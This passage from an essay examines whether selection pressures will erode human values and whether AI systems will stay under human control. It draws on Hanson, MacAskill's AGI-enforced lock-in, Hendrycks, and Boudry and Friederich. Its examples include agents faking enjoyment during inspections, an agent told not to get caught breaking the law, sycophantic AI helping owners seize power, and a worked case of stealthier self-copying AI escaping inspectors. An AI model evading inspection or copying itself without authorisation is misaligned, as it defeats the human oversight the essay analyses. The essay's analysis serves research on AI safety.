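In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson agrees that people could escape his prediction by stopping evolution or slowing it greatly, but he thinks the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Doing so would require a strong government over the whole civilisation, and it would work only until that civilisation met others that had kept expanding. He also thinks a static civilisation in a changing universe would risk "rot", slowly losing influence while it held on to its old values.

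The danger of rot seems greatest if a government prevents all change. A government that protected only a few values could still allow new technology and new ways of living, as Bostrom intends. The danger from other civilisations is harder to avoid, but it might be billions of years away, and the government could prepare for it.

Hanson's claim that selection adapts to any government is a more immediate problem. If officials subsidised eudaemonic minds, selection would favour whoever was best at getting the subsidy. A bundle of hired modules might learn to fake enjoyment during inspections. Officials would need a test of consciousness or enjoyment that was harder to fake than to pass honestly, and they would have to keep improving it as the fakes improved. Hanson later added that there may be stable conditions in which maximising reproduction also serves other values. Bostrom's taxes are meant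 to create such conditions, but Hanson thinks the conditions would be hard to maintain for long and might drift towards supporting different values.

### What happens when selection is weak?

Weakening selection would not be enough to preserve human values. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that selection among cultures is already weak and that their values are drifting as a result. One person can easily try a new song or gadget, but would find it much harder to abandon a norm or status marker that everyone around them shares, so norms and status markers improve mainly when whole cultures succeed or fail. Today's cultures face less pressure than those of a few centuries ago, resemble one another more, and change faster from within.

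If a thousand villages change their customs about marriage and children more or less at random, any village left with too few children will empty and its neighbours will resettle it, so workable customs survive. If all the villages merge into one rich society, nobody is left to replace it when its customs drift in a harmful direction. Hanson thinks falling fertility is one consequence of this drift. He expects population to fall and innovation then to stop, after a little more than half a century's worth of progress at earlier rates.

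Digital minds could replace the missing workers, but they would learn their norms from us, and those norms might drift just as ours do. But Hanson expects selection on digital minds to be much stronger. If regulation allowed unlimited copying, wages would fall to subsistence, as in his account of how the dreamtime ends, and cultures that handled this badly could succumb to poverty, disease or war. He is less sure how varied digital cultures would be, because cheap communication would make them more alike, but groups might manage the change from human to digital workers differently.

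He also worries that frightened humans would control digital minds so tightly that they could not form cultures of their own. Drift would then continue for everybody, which he considers a neglected downside of AI safety work. But his remedy for drift is the kind of selection that Bostrom fears. Poverty and war might remove customs that lead to too few children, but they could also remove music and friendship if these did not help people survive or reproduce. Preserving such things therefore requires protection from both drift and selection.

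### Could institutions preserve values?

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could provide that protection. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost all human work at least as well as humans. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He explains that values have changed so much partly because people die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and cannot create institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. Technology could remove all these limits.

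MacAskill describes how a dominant power could keep a constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI the power to do so. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they had kept to their purpose. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty.

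A government would not need all this at the start. It might be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 60% chance of completing ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, and a 42% chance of completing seventeen, which would take 1.3 million years. To last indefinitely, it would have to make each stage safer than the one before.

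Living forever and designing their successors would also help rulers keep power. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design their citizens might not even need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. The methods that could preserve friendship and music could therefore preserve a tyranny equally well. Even well-meaning people might end moral progress by giving their children fixed opinions.

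MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have lasting effects on the future. He guesses that the variance in the value of possible futures will shrink by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

The scheme is a serious answer to Hanson's worry about drift, since it provides a fixed standard for correcting each generation. Its first step is the weakest, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goal they intend and verify that it has it. The original would also have to apply old rules to a world it was not trained on, a problem Bostrom's safety pacts share. And a country whose constitution prevented drift would still be vulnerable to faster-growing neighbours unless it dominated them or could defend itself. MacAskill thinks a dominant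 power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first successful AGI project would become a world government in practice. That would meet Assadi's first condition, but most people would have had no say in which values it preserved.

### Are AI systems domesticated?

AI systems already offer a test of whether people can control selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour selfish systems. He imagines one firm telling its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. He also expects companies to drop human checks that slow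 their systems down. Many generations of AI could pass in the time it takes to raise a child, so the effects of selection might build up quickly.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The systems that selection favours could therefore be adaptation-executors, which need not have reproduction as a goal. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives this selection.

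The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection also hold for dog breeding. Yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a definition of selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. Most house cats hardly qualify by that test, since they choose their own mates. AI systems qualify so far, because people decide which ones to build, copy and withdraw. In Harris's model, too, humans allocate the computing power at first.

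Boudry and Friederich point out that competition made flying safer because passengers avoided airlines that crashed. But passengers have an unusually strong interest in safety because their own lives are at risk. A company that buys an AI agent to outcompete its rivals may not mind if the agent harms someone else. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has more varied uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but they reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though their crops sometimes turned poisonous. They also warn that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to kill.

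Breeding AI systems for usefulness can have other bad effects. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* predicts, as Boudry and Friederich do, that selection will make AI systems submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. A sycophantic system would not try to seize power itself, but it might help its owner do so.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026) shows that controlling reproduction is not enough to prevent undesirable traits if the people in control look only at profit. The researchers started with 20 AI agents, each with slightly different instructions for running a service that answers arithmetic questions. They replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one, whose instructions were an altered copy of those of one of the five most profitable agents. For comparison, they also ran a version with randomly chosen parents. By Boudry and Friederich's test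 these agents were domesticated, since the researchers arranged every replacement, but breeding for profit still produced undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The experiment was small and simple, and real companies also have to worry about laws and their reputations.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether selection could favour AI systems that help humans. Helping slows an AI lineage's immediate reproduction, but it can strengthen the people whose resources the lineage depends on. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone. This resembles the earlier example in which a lineage did best when only a third of its members gambled. The systems don't need to care about people or decide to cooperate. Under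 other conditions, selection favours no helpfulness at all, and a lineage may depend on human resources but gain no advantage over its rivals by helping the people who supply them.

The dispute has since moved to whether AI systems will remain domesticated. In an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from the environment. They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry called their paper important, and he and Friederich had already accepted that systems that reproduced without supervision could be a grave danger. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely dangerous AI evolution is, since they agree on what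 would make it dangerous.

Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Their reason, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, is that any imperfect control will select for traits that help systems escape it. Suppose inspectors delete 90% of the unauthorised copies that ordinary systems make, but only 80% of those made by a stealthier type. If both types copy themselves equally often, the stealthier type doubles relative to the other in every round. It could go from one in a thousand to half the population in ten rounds, even though the inspectors deleted most of its copies.

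Complete control would also have to cover every country. A government that let its AI systems copy themselves freely might gain an economic or military lead over more careful rivals, who would then be under pressure to do the same. Countries would therefore need either a way to verify one another's restraint or defences strong enough that they did not have to rely on it.
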